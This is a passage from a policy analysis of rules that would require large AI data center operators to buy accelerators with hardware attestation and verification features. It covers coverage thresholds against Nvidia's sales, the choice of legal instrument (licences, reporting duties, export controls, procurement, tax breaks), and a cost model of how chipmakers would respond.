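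Nvidia's breakdown of its data center revenue is the better source. Nvidia (2026) defines one category, Hyperscale, as "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". The other category covers all remaining customers, including smaller AI clouds and industrial companies. Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion total, or 56 percent, in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year earlier, it brought in $35.1 billion of $51.2 billion, or 69 percent, according to Nvidia's own table. Sales in the other category nearly tripled over that year.

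Nvidia's hyperscale category includes more than the five companies. In the quarter to January 2026, the category made up 68 percent of data center revenue in Nvidia's table, but Nvidia's finance chief put the top five customers at "a little over 50%". Epoch AI uses 53 percent. Hyperscale's share in the latest quarter was 56 percent. If the five still make up the same share of the category, they account for 56 × 53/68, or about 44 percent, of data center revenue. They cannot exceed the whole category, so the five buy between 44 and 56 percent of what Nvidia sells to data centers.

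Call that share *h*, and let *f* be the fraction of the remaining sales that goes to operators above the threshold. The covered share *s* is then

*s* = *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

A high threshold might be 900,000 H100-equivalents owned by one company. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, had about 852,000 at the end of 2025, so this threshold would cover only the five larger owners, and *f* would be zero.

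A middle threshold of 100,000 adds CoreWeave, SpaceXAI (about 550,000) and Tesla (which reported 120,000). These three together hold around a fifth of the Nvidia capacity outside the five. There is little evidence about other companies. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined, which implies that few of those 15 were above the threshold. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 for *f* seems reasonable.

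The low threshold, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is about $200 million worth of Blackwells. It would cover most AI clouds, but there is no public data on how much Nvidia sells to buyers below it, so the range of 0.7 to 0.95 for *f* is a guess.

A rule in one country covers less demand than this. Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that build computing capacity in countries other than the United States. Local companies own many of these projects. The table's last column assumes that an American rule covers none of the sales to these projects and that their share of revenue has not changed.

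| Threshold for one company, in H100-equivalents | Cost in Blackwells, up to | Assumed *f* | Covered share of Nvidia's sales if every country adopts the rule | Covered share under a US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | $18 billion | 0 | 44–56% | 44–56% |
| 100,000 | $2 billion | 0.2–0.5 | 55–78% | 52–70% |
| 10,000 | $200 million | 0.7–0.95 | 83–98% | 73–84% |

These ranges are rough because they sort companies by what they owned at the end of 2025 but use sales from late 2026. CoreWeave, which planned to double its power capacity during 2026, has probably crossed the high line since then. The ranges also use dollar sales as a stand-in for the number of chips, although the five get discounts and so receive slightly more chips per dollar. Finally, they assume that a US rule would cover American companies' data centers abroad. If it applied only in the United States, every figure in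 the last column would be lower, but it is hard to tell by how much because Epoch's ownership estimates don't include the chips' locations.

Five companies account for most of the demand the rule can capture. Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, more than Amazon and Google together. A rule covering all five companies would capture about half of Nvidia's sales. Under a US rule, lowering the threshold to 100,000 would add perhaps ten percentage points while bringing in only a small number of companies. Lowering it to 10,000 would add more sales than that, but the regulator would have to supervise far more companies.

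Nvidia is probably the hardest chipmaker to cover. Epoch AI relies on 2024 estimates that attribute most of AMD's data center GPU sales to Meta and Microsoft, so more than half of AMD's sales would be covered at any of these thresholds. Google has kept nearly all its TPUs, though Broadcom, Google's partner on the chips, plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### Owner, operator and tenant

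The estimates above assign every chip to its owner, who is often not the company using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, and that both owned very little of it. Capacity can also be rented more than once. CoreWeave rents the chips at its Helios site to Microsoft, which rents out some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers.

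The duty to buy verified hardware should fall on whoever chooses the accelerators. That is usually the owner, who can write attestation into the purchase contract and refuse hardware that lacks it. A landlord who supplies land, power and a building doesn't choose the accelerators. If a separate company runs the servers, it should be required to keep attestation switched on and let the regulator's verifier reach the machines. If the rule requires claims about the workload, the tenant has to cooperate as well, because only the tenant knows what its software is doing.

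An owner-only test would leave a large gap, though. OpenAI could rent from 20 small clouds, each just below the threshold, and none of them would have to buy verified chips. The rule should therefore also apply when a cloud company buys chips for a tenant that is above the threshold. This is possible when the company builds a site for one customer under a long contract, because it knows who the customer is when it orders the chips. For GPUs rented out a few at a time by the hour, the company can't identify the tenants in advance, so only the owner's total can count.

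The law should also define ownership broadly. Outside investors own part of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have joint owners. If only legal title counted, a company could stay below the threshold by putting each new building into a separate partnership. The total should include everything that a company and its affiliates own, control through a joint venture or rent on long contracts. Amazon and Anthropic would then both count the same chips, but this is harmless because the total only determines whether a company is covered.

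Nvidia has complicated these roles further. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease payments for a campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. OpenAI will be the tenant for 20 years. The site will use only Nvidia's computing hardware, with limited exceptions, so the choice of chipmaker is already settled even though the site will open in stages from Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Nvidia has also committed to buy $36 billion of services from AI cloud companies that buy its hardware, though this obligation shrinks as other customers use the capacity. If the duty extended to large tenants, Nvidia might become a covered operator.

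### Capacity spread over many sites

If the threshold applied to each building, it would miss a lot of capacity even if no company tried to evade it. Epoch AI's list of large data centers includes 11 Google sites that had AI capacity at the start of March 2026. Nine of them were below 100,000 H100-equivalents, and those nine held about 590,000 of the 940,000 at all 11. Three of the nine are in the Omaha area, with 65,000, 80,000 and 92,000. Applying the threshold to each company's total holdings solves this problem, and the regulator then doesn't need to decide whether two neighbouring buildings are one data center.

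Deliberate splitting is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so even fairly small data centers may need monitoring. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for hidden buildings. Drafts of a treaty against superintelligence set very low cluster limits for similar reasons.

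But Scher and Thiergart have governments in mind, and expect splitting when an agreement forbids large runs. A purchasing rule doesn't forbid them, so a company that splits its cluster only avoids the extra cost of verified chips. The additional sites, slower connections and separate companies would probably cost more than that. Splitting could become worthwhile if a specification made the chips much slower or exposed the company's secrets.

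A developer might also divide its work among several cloud providers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts the chip-hours a customer uses and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. Somebody would have to combine the counts, since a customer can stay below the warning level at every provider even if its total exceeds the limit. The combined count could support a limit on training runs, but chip-hours accumulate only after the chips are installed, so the regulator has to rely on long-term contracts to apply the rule to purchases.

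### Thresholds that age

In September 2024, the largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list had 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026 the record was 760,000, doubling about every seven months. Thresholds for training runs become outdated in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold. It also finds that training computation for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The EU can revise its threshold under Article 51(3) of the act, but the article contains no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

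A fixed capacity threshold keeps influencing chipmakers over time because companies keep growing past it, so the share of demand it covers tends to rise. But the rule also gradually extends to companies no one intended to regulate. If a cloud company has 25,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its fleet every year, it reaches 100,000 in two years, even if its size relative to the leaders hasn't changed.

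*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes technical thresholds as always imperfect but still feasible, and calls for monitoring and renegotiating them. For a purchasing rule, the regulator should revise the threshold by formula on a fixed date. For example, it could adjust the threshold each year so that the companies above it buy 60 percent of the accelerators sold in the country, and announce the new number two years before it takes effect. Chipmakers need that much notice to change a design, and a formula based on purchases would keep the covered share fairly steady. However, the formula would require better data than anyone has now. Epoch AI's estimates depend heavily on financial analysts and company remarks, which is acceptable for research but would be hard to defend in court.

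### Training, inference and small operators

A capacity threshold covers both training a model and running it for users, known as inference. This is an advantage because the same chips can do both, and OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training and the rest for inference. Scher and Thiergart also expect that future agreements may have to cover inference or the later stages of training. If the regulator wants to cover inference, the drafter should leave out the executive order's network condition, because a cluster can serve many users without the fast connections that training needs.

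A rule this broad also covers a lot of computing unrelated to frontier AI. Five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. That is at most about two fifths of the world's total, which was more than 15 million according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google and Meta also use accelerators to choose advertisements and posts. If the rule exempted such work, the owner could reassign the exempt chips to a training run the next day, and the rule would cover a smaller share of sales. Graphics cards sold to consumers are a better candidate for exemption, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

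Small operators can fairly object to any single threshold. Suppose a company with 99,000 H100-equivalents wants to buy another 2,000. If crossing the threshold put its entire fleet under the rule, those 2,000 would be very expensive, and some companies would stop growing at 99,000. The rule should therefore apply only to purchases made after a company has crossed the threshold. Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent acceptable. For a new fleet worth $2 billion, that would be $20 million to $40 million, which a company of that size can absorb.

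The drafter can make the threshold even less abrupt by adding duties as a company's chip holdings grow. Companies might have to register their chips from 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would also supply the ownership data used in the revision formula. Attestation of identity and firmware could start at 100,000, and any duty that requires a redesigned accelerator at 900,000. But that last step would cover only 44 to 56 percent of Nvidia's sales, so sparing smaller operators would weaken the pressure on Nvidia to build the missing features, which is where pressure is most needed.

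## Choosing the legal instrument

A specification and a threshold have no effect until a law requires operators to follow them. The main options are a licence to run a large cluster, a duty to report on it, a security certificate, the terms of government purchases, and conditions on public land, permits or subsidies. The table compares how they would work in the United States. The starting times are rough, and only some of them have an American precedent.

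| Instrument | Whom it binds | Pull on demand for verified hardware | Time to start | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to run a large cluster | Every operator above the threshold | Strongest, since the cluster can't run without verified chips | Years at home; days for data centers abroad, through export controls | An act of Congress at home; an agency announcement abroad |
| Reporting duty | Every operator above the threshold | None by itself; moderate if attested reports save the operator money or time | About three months under existing law | A president's signature |
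| Security certificate | Companies that want what the certificate unlocks | Strong if it unlocks chips, weak if it unlocks only federal customers | About a year, so that operators and auditors can prepare | An agency announcement |
| Government procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Small in volume, but with money behind it | The next round of contracts | New terms in the next contract |
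| Conditions on land, permits or subsidies | Companies that accept the benefit | Depends on what the benefit is worth | Months for land and permits; longer for taxes | A president's signature for land; an act of Congress for taxes |

No known federal law requires a licence for a large cluster inside the United States, so a licensing rule would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Procurement is much easier to start, because an agency can require attestation in its next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends using procurement for AI oversight more generally, with governments requiring independent audits of the AI companies they buy from and setting the strictest terms in areas such as health and defense.

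But a cloud company can put verified chips in the few buildings that serve the government and buy any chips it likes for the rest. FedRAMP has the same weakness, since it approves particular cloud services rather than all of a company's hardware. Either instrument could give a new product its first customers without putting many of a chipmaker's sales at risk.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

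President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about the industries that support national defense. The department's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, quotes the relevant clause, which allows the government to require reports and records and to inspect a company's "premises or property".

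The department sent AI developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. In September it proposed that companies report every quarter on any cluster or training run above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months. They would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. A company that fell below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports of no change. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged the department to add a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees.

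The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The order had lasted less than 15 months. A later president could revive the reporting duty as quickly as Trump ended it, provided Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

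None of this affected hardware, because a company could answer by copying figures from its own inventory. The act's power to require reports might cover reports signed by the chips themselves, but it doesn't obviously let the government tell a company which chips to buy. So under this act, the government can influence hardware only through the kind of report it accepts.

### Making attested reports the cheaper way to comply

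Suppose a regulator offers operators two ways to report. An operator can submit its own figures, and auditors then visit its sites, count servers, read purchase records and interview staff. Or it can submit an attested report, in which the chips sign the figures they are able to prove, and the auditors check only the rest. The regulator has not told anyone to buy a particular chip. But if *c* is the yearly extra cost of verified hardware, *A* the yearly cost of a full audit and *a* the cost of the lighter one, verified hardware is the cheaper way to comply whenever

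*c* < *A* − *a*.

For a $2 billion fleet that lasts five years, verification that adds 1 percent to the price, the low end of what Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable, would cost $20 million, or $4 million a year. The lighter audit would have to save more than that. For an $18 billion fleet, the extra cost would be $36 million a year. But auditors work from samples, so a fleet nine times as large doesn't cost nine times as much to audit. Cheaper audits would therefore persuade the smaller covered operators first, but most of the demand comes from the five largest.

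Faster approval is a better incentive for the largest companies because its value grows with the size of the fleet. Hardware that loses its value evenly over five years loses about 0.055 percent of its price each day. If attestation adds 1 percent to the price, it pays for itself once it gets the chips running 18 days sooner, or 37 days sooner if it adds 2 percent, whether the fleet costs $2 billion or $18 billion. Faster approval saves money only if the chips would otherwise sit idle, so the approval must be one that the operator can't obtain during construction. A reporting duty alone doesn't make operators wait, which is a reason to combine it with a licence.

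Export controls already contain a similar bargain. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, opened its "validated end user" status to data centers abroad. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* promises "quick and reliable export" to operators approved in advance. Once an operator meets strict requirements, its suppliers can ship under a general authorisation instead of applying for individual licences, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. BIS relied on paperwork and inspections for proof that operators met the requirements, but signed reports from chips could serve the same purpose.

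Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to fit attestation into an audit. They grade audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence they provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception that matters, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A regulator could require a certain level and let operators use attestation to reach it with fewer visits, although the scale itself doesn't depend on chip features.

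Offering attestation as an alternative to ordinary reporting works only if ordinary reporting is burdensome. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would mostly have filled in a form, so attestation would have saved it almost no work. To give companies a reason to choose attestation, a regulator therefore has to start by requiring demanding audits, which companies will resist.

Attestation still misses chips that nobody enrolled, so the auditors should spend the time they save looking for those.

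Chipmakers have a modest incentive to add the feature. In the $2 billion example, if the lighter audit saved $4 million a year, a customer buying 40,000 Blackwell GPUs could pay an extra $500 per GPU, which is about the most a chipmaker could charge for the feature. A chipmaker that leaves it out forgoes the $500 but still sells the GPU, because the customer can choose the full audit.

### Security conditions for validated end users

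The 2025 diffusion rule attached much more detailed conditions to validated end user status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required an operator's data centers to meet the controls associated with FedRAMP High, FedRAMP's strictest level, plus nine more from a NIST catalogue. Every year an accredited assessor, rather than the chips themselves, had to attest that the data centers met these controls. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

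Twice a year, the operator also had to count the advanced chips at each facility and account for any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. BIS would have relied on these counts to check, for example, that an American company with the broadest status kept no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States. Attestation could have made the counts harder to falsify, but the guidelines did not require it.

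The guidelines came closest to regulating the hardware itself in a clause requiring "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". Petrie and colleagues see this clause as a possible basis for requiring security and encryption features, and a neighbouring clause on the seizure of chips as a possible basis for requiring tamper response. Neither clause named a feature of the accelerator, so an operator could have argued that seals, alarms and monitoring software were enough.

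Another condition did restrict which accelerators an operator could use. The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips made by companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. So the United States has already written a rule that limits which accelerators data centers may depend on. That rule sorted chips by where their makers were based, but a drafter could use the same kind of clause to sort them by what can be verified about them.

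The certificate was valuable because it gave operators access to chips. An operator that broke the terms could lose its status and be denied future chip allocations or export licences, which is a far greater threat than losing federal customers. But the conditions applied only to companies that wanted to build abroad, so an American company that built only at home could ignore them.

BIS took a year and a half to withdraw the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, it told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But it did not repeal the text, and the baseline security duties were still in the Code of Federal Regulations when their start date, 15 January 2026, passed. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations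 for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described the rule as in "regulatory purgatory" and warned companies that a later administration could start enforcing it. In May 2026, BIS was still explaining which of its older licence requirements applied despite the policy of non-enforcement. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, 22 months after issuing it.

Morgan Lewis reports that after the rule ended, the Trump administration imposed many of the same requirements through individual deals and licences. When it authorised chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, it announced that the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Demand for secure data centers evidently continued after the change of government. But a chipmaker can't easily design a product around terms that vary from deal to deal and may not be public.

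### Licences for data centers abroad

The rule that replaced the diffusion framework applies to companies that rent out computing power. For years, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could still rent one in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that selling access to computing capacity was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The new rule narrows that exemption.

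The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator has to obtain the licence. Owners and operators of data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the precision-adjusted measure of chip speed that export controls use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't stay under it by dividing the work among linked sites, according to Morrison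 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule's summary mentions licences, customer checks and reports, but no hardware features. However, one of its exemptions resembles the bargain described above. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless they are going to an American company and the exporter files certain reports. BIS could plausibly offer a similar exemption to operators whose chips verify their own location.

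Foreign operators have some reason to want better evidence. Morgan Lewis advises them not to rely on standard contract clauses and customers' assurances, because a company can break the rules by ignoring signs that a violation is likely. In July 2025, one exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty partly on that basis. Petrie and colleagues suggest that attestation could show that chips are still where the operator reported them and have done only the work it declared. But attestation can't show who owns a customer, which the new rule depends on.

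BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, with public comments to follow. No other instrument in the table can take effect so quickly, and BIS could probably use this instrument to require verified hardware in foreign data centers that import American chips. But it doesn't cover companies that buy chips in the United States and install them there, which is how companies build the biggest American clusters.

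### Public land and tax breaks

Governments can also attach conditions to things that data center developers want from them. China, for example, has restricted the chips that state-funded data centers may use. The best example so far in the United States is Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build AI data centers there (Biden, 2025, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*).

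The leases were to require each company to obtain enough new clean power for its data center, according to the summary of the order in PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). A lease could require verified chips in the same way. As the landlord, the government could probably enforce this requirement easily. But it would cover only the chips on federal sites, and a developer that disliked it could build on private land.

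President Trump replaced the order on 23 July 2025, just over six months after it was issued. The new order still offers federal land and adds faster permits, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A government could reserve the fastest permits for data centers with verified hardware. Developers value speed, but a delay during permitting costs them less than one after the chips have arrived.

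A tax break could affect far more chips. American companies can deduct much of the cost of new equipment from their taxable income at once, instead of over several years. Senator Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would generally deny this immediate deduction to AI data centers without a high green-building rating, as King & Spalding explain.

A drafter could instead make verified hardware the condition for deducting the full price immediately. For a company that pays tax at 21 percent and uses a discount rate of 8 percent, the immediate deduction is worth about 2.6 percent of the price more than the usual five-year schedule for computers. That comes to $52 million on a $2 billion fleet, while verified hardware would add $20 million to $40 million to the cost, using Petrie and Aarne's figure of 1 or 2 percent. A profitable cloud company would therefore have good reason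 to buy the verified chips. Companies with no taxable profit, which may include some of the fast-growing AI clouds, would have much less reason to.

The bill's definition of an AI data center would need to change. It requires at least one graphics processing unit and at least 20 percent of the center's space or activity to be devoted to AI, though the text doesn't specify how to measure that share. Google could argue that a building full of TPUs falls outside the definition because it contains no graphics processing units. A hardware rule should instead refer to accelerators and define them by performance.

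Warner's other main proposal, the Secure AI Act, regulates models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency the weights of a powerful new model, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. Those who refused could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. As King & Spalding describe it, the bill would not make developers wait for the agency's approval or fix the problems it found. It also defines a frontier model by its abilities, so the government would not need to know how much computing went into it. Such a law creates little demand for chips that can measure a training run. King & Spalding consider both bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends.

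### Rules that end before the chip is ready

A chipmaker has to judge whether a rule will still exist when its new chip goes on sale. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that developing the security features would take at least 18 months, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the chips are in use. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, and the order on federal sites lasted just over six months. BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule four months after issuing it. If any of these had required a new hardware feature, a chipmaker that started work the day the requirement came out would not have finished before it was dropped.

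A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the rule. If the government has a chance *q* of dropping the rule in any given year, and the chip takes *L* years, then the covered share a chipmaker can expect when the chip goes on sale is

*s* × (1 − *q*)^*L*,

where *s* is the covered share today. An American rule with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover about 60 percent of Nvidia's sales. With a three-year design and a 30 percent chance of repeal each year, the expected share falls to 21 percent. Lowering the threshold to 10,000 would raise it only to about 27 percent, and the regulator would have many more companies to supervise. Cutting the yearly chance of repeal to 5 percent would raise it to 51 percent. A drafter who wants to influence chip design should therefore work harder on making the rule last than on making it broad.

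Such rules are probably less fragile than the American record makes them look. Biden issued two of the three in his last week in office, and all three fell after the same change of president. Other chip rules have survived that change. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Morrison Foerster describes an uneven trend toward wider controls since then. BIS can change these controls almost overnight, so they seem to have lasted more because both parties want to slow China's military use of AI than because of their legal form. A rule on verified hardware might last longer if its stated purpose were to prevent model theft and chip smuggling, which politicians in both parties already care about.

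An act of Congress is harder to repeal than an order, but an agency can still decline to enforce it, as BIS did with the diffusion rule for 18 months. Private contracts offer some protection, because operators that have promised lenders, insurers or customers to use attested hardware will keep buying it for a while after enforcement stops. A reporting duty could start making attestation routine now, using the identity and firmware checks that existing chips support. That duty would not persuade Nvidia to redesign an accelerator, and a law meant to do so would need to stay in force for several years.

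## Predicting how chipmakers respond

A chipmaker will redesign an accelerator to suit regulated buyers if refusing would cost it more than complying. Nobody outside the company knows either cost well, so several inputs to the model below are guesses. The model is only an illustration, but it can show which parts of a rule affect the decision most.

### The chipmaker's calculation

Suppose a company sells $400 billion worth of accelerators a year, slightly less than Nvidia's current rate, and keeps 70 percent of that after paying for manufacturing. Its yearly profit *M* is then $280 billion. A buyer requirement will stop covered operators from buying its next generation of chips unless those chips have a particular feature. Four quantities determine how much of *M* the company risks by leaving the feature out:

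- *s*, the covered share of its sales
- *k*, the chance that the rule is still in force when the new chips ship
- *w*, the chance that the government waives the rule because no compliant chips are on sale
- *r*, the fraction of the refused chips that the company can sell to buyers outside the rule

Adding the feature costs money too. The company pays *F* once to design it and *U* to manufacture it in a year's worth of chips. It also loses profit *D* on sales to buyers who distrust the feature and go elsewhere. Over one year of sales, the company does better by adding the feature when

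*s* × *k* × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*) × *M* > *F* + *U* + *D*.

In the model, the company absorbs these costs, although it could probably charge customers for some of them. The model also covers only one year. A standoff might last longer, because a company that refused and then changed its mind would still need years to redesign the chip.

### What the feature would cost

Published cost figures are scarce, and most are targets rather than measurements. The best figure for added chip area comes from James Petrie, whose scattered security blocks would use 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. In this illustration, manufacturing accounts for 30 percent of the GPU's price. If manufacturing cost rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the blocks add 0.15 percent to the price, or $75 on a $50,000 GPU. For the whole company, *U* is $0.6 billion a year.

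Aarne, Fist and Withers gave the only published estimate of design effort, 18 months to four years. If 500 engineers worked for four years at $500,000 each per year, *F* would be $1 billion. A late launch could hurt the company more than the engineers' pay. A one-month delay would postpone about $23 billion in profit, but the model omits this because customers would probably keep buying the older chips in the meantime.

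A guarantee processor would cost much more. Petrie and Aarne would accept a 5 percent increase in the cost of a data center if regulations required the device. Five percent of the price of the accelerators alone is $20 billion a year. If the device missed that target and added 10 percent, it would cost $40 billion a year. Neither figure accounts for any loss of speed.

The remaining cost, *D*, comes from buyers' distrust. Chinese buyers are the most likely to reject a chip with American verification features, but they now provide little of Nvidia's revenue. Faisal notes that the company made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. If the illustrative company lost 2 percent of its sales, *D* would be $5.6 billion.

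The security blocks therefore cost $7.2 billion in total and the guarantee processor $26.6 billion. Distrust accounts for most of the cost of the blocks. If distrust spread to all "sovereign AI" projects, which made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, its cost (*D*) alone would be $42 billion, more than any of the engineering costs above.

### A low and a high covered share

A procurement rule, or a rule in one medium-sized country, might cover 10 percent of the company's sales. An American rule with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover about 60 percent. Suppose the chance of a waiver is one half and the new chip takes three years. A fragile rule, with a 30 percent chance of repeal each year, has a 34 percent chance of surviving that long, compared with 86 percent for a durable rule with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year.

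The fraction of refused chips that the company can resell depends on how scarce chips are. In a shortage, buyers outside the rule have unfilled orders. Suppose they would buy 50 percent more chips than they do now. At 10 percent coverage, they could buy all the refused chips, so the company risks nothing. At 60 percent coverage, they could buy a third of the refused chips, which is 20 percent of the company's output.

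In the last column of the table, a mandate replaces the buyer requirement and forbids the company to sell any accelerator without the feature. No unregulated buyers are left, so *s* is 1 and *r* is 0.

| Profit at risk in one year, in billions of dollars | Buyer requirement, 10% of sales covered | Buyer requirement, 60% of sales covered | Mandate on all sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile rule, plentiful chips | 4.8 | 28.8 | 48 |
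| Fragile rule, shortage | 0 | 19.2 | 48 |
| Durable rule, plentiful chips | 12 | 72 | 120 |
| Durable rule, shortage | 0 | 48 | 120 |

With 10 percent of sales covered, the company adds the $7.2 billion security blocks only if the rule is durable and chips are plentiful, and it never adds the $26.6 billion guarantee processor. With 60 percent covered, it always adds the blocks, and it adds the guarantee processor if the rule is durable. If the rule is fragile, it adds the processor only when chips are plentiful, and the margin is too thin to rely on. The mandate is enough to make the company add either feature in every row.

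In a shortage, a rule that covers too small a share of sales puts none of a chipmaker's profit at risk, because other buyers can take everything the covered operators refuse. With these numbers, the threshold is a third of sales. Several small countries that each adopted the rule separately would achieve nothing until their combined share passed that threshold.

### How shortage weakens the buyers

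Chips are now scarce. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take the chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment on the report. A seller that can impose such terms has little reason to worry about losing a buyer who asks for an extra feature.

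A shortage makes compliance cheaper, because a chip that a distrustful buyer turns down can be sold to the next customer in the queue. If *D* falls to zero, the blocks cost $1.6 billion and the guarantee processor costs $21 billion. These lower costs don't change the results in the two shortage rows.

When the rule covers most of the market, the regulator benefits from limits on how many chips the uncovered buyers can buy and run. To absorb a fifth of the company's output, they would have to find another $80 billion a year for chips, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. A few might manage it by renting the chips to covered operators, and the chipmaker would then lose hardly any sales. During a shortage, the effectiveness of a buyer requirement therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to large tenants as well as owners.

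The chipmaker also has to guess what the market will look like when its new chip goes on sale. A shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2029, and a company that expects supply to catch up with demand would take the rule more seriously than the shortage rows imply.

### A vendor that buyers cannot leave

The chance of a waiver is probably the weakest guess in the model, because the chipmaker can influence it. If a rule covered 60 percent of sales and the company refused to comply, the rule would block $240 billion in purchases a year. Few governments would keep it in force for long, and a dominant vendor that knows this can refuse to comply and expect a waiver. Covering a larger share of sales puts more revenue at risk, but it also makes a waiver more likely.

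If the rule is fragile and there is a shortage, the company still adds the security blocks as long as it puts the chance of a waiver below 81 percent. It adds the guarantee processor only if it puts that chance below about 31 percent. A regulator facing a dominant vendor can therefore hope to get cheap features through a buyer requirement, but expensive ones only if it can convince the vendor that it won't grant a waiver.

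The company can also spend money to weaken the rule. In the same case, reducing the chance that the rule binds by one percentage point is worth $1.1 billion to the company. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip-export bill, the Gain AI Act, which was dropped from the previous year's defense bill. Lobbying costs so little by comparison that a chipmaker has good reason to try it even if it rarely works. A mandate gives the company even more reason to lobby. A buyer requirement would also give Microsoft, Amazon and the other large operators a reason to lobby, because it would delay their projects.

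The government could reduce the need for waivers by replacing the ban with a charge. An operator could still buy chips without the feature but would pay the government, say, 5 percent of their price. No project would have to stop, so the government would find it easier to keep the rule. But the charge would also put less pressure on chipmakers, since it would come to at most $12 billion a year on $240 billion of purchases. In a shortage, operators would pay the charge and the chipmaker would lose nothing.

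A compliant rival changes the situation much more. Once covered operators can buy compliant chips, the government no longer needs to grant waivers, and the dominant vendor loses sales that it may not win back. Smaller chipmakers have the most to gain from complying first. If a rival with $20 billion in yearly sales won 5 percent of the $240 billion, its sales would grow by 60 percent. A mandate gives no chipmaker this advantage, because all of them have to comply at the same time.

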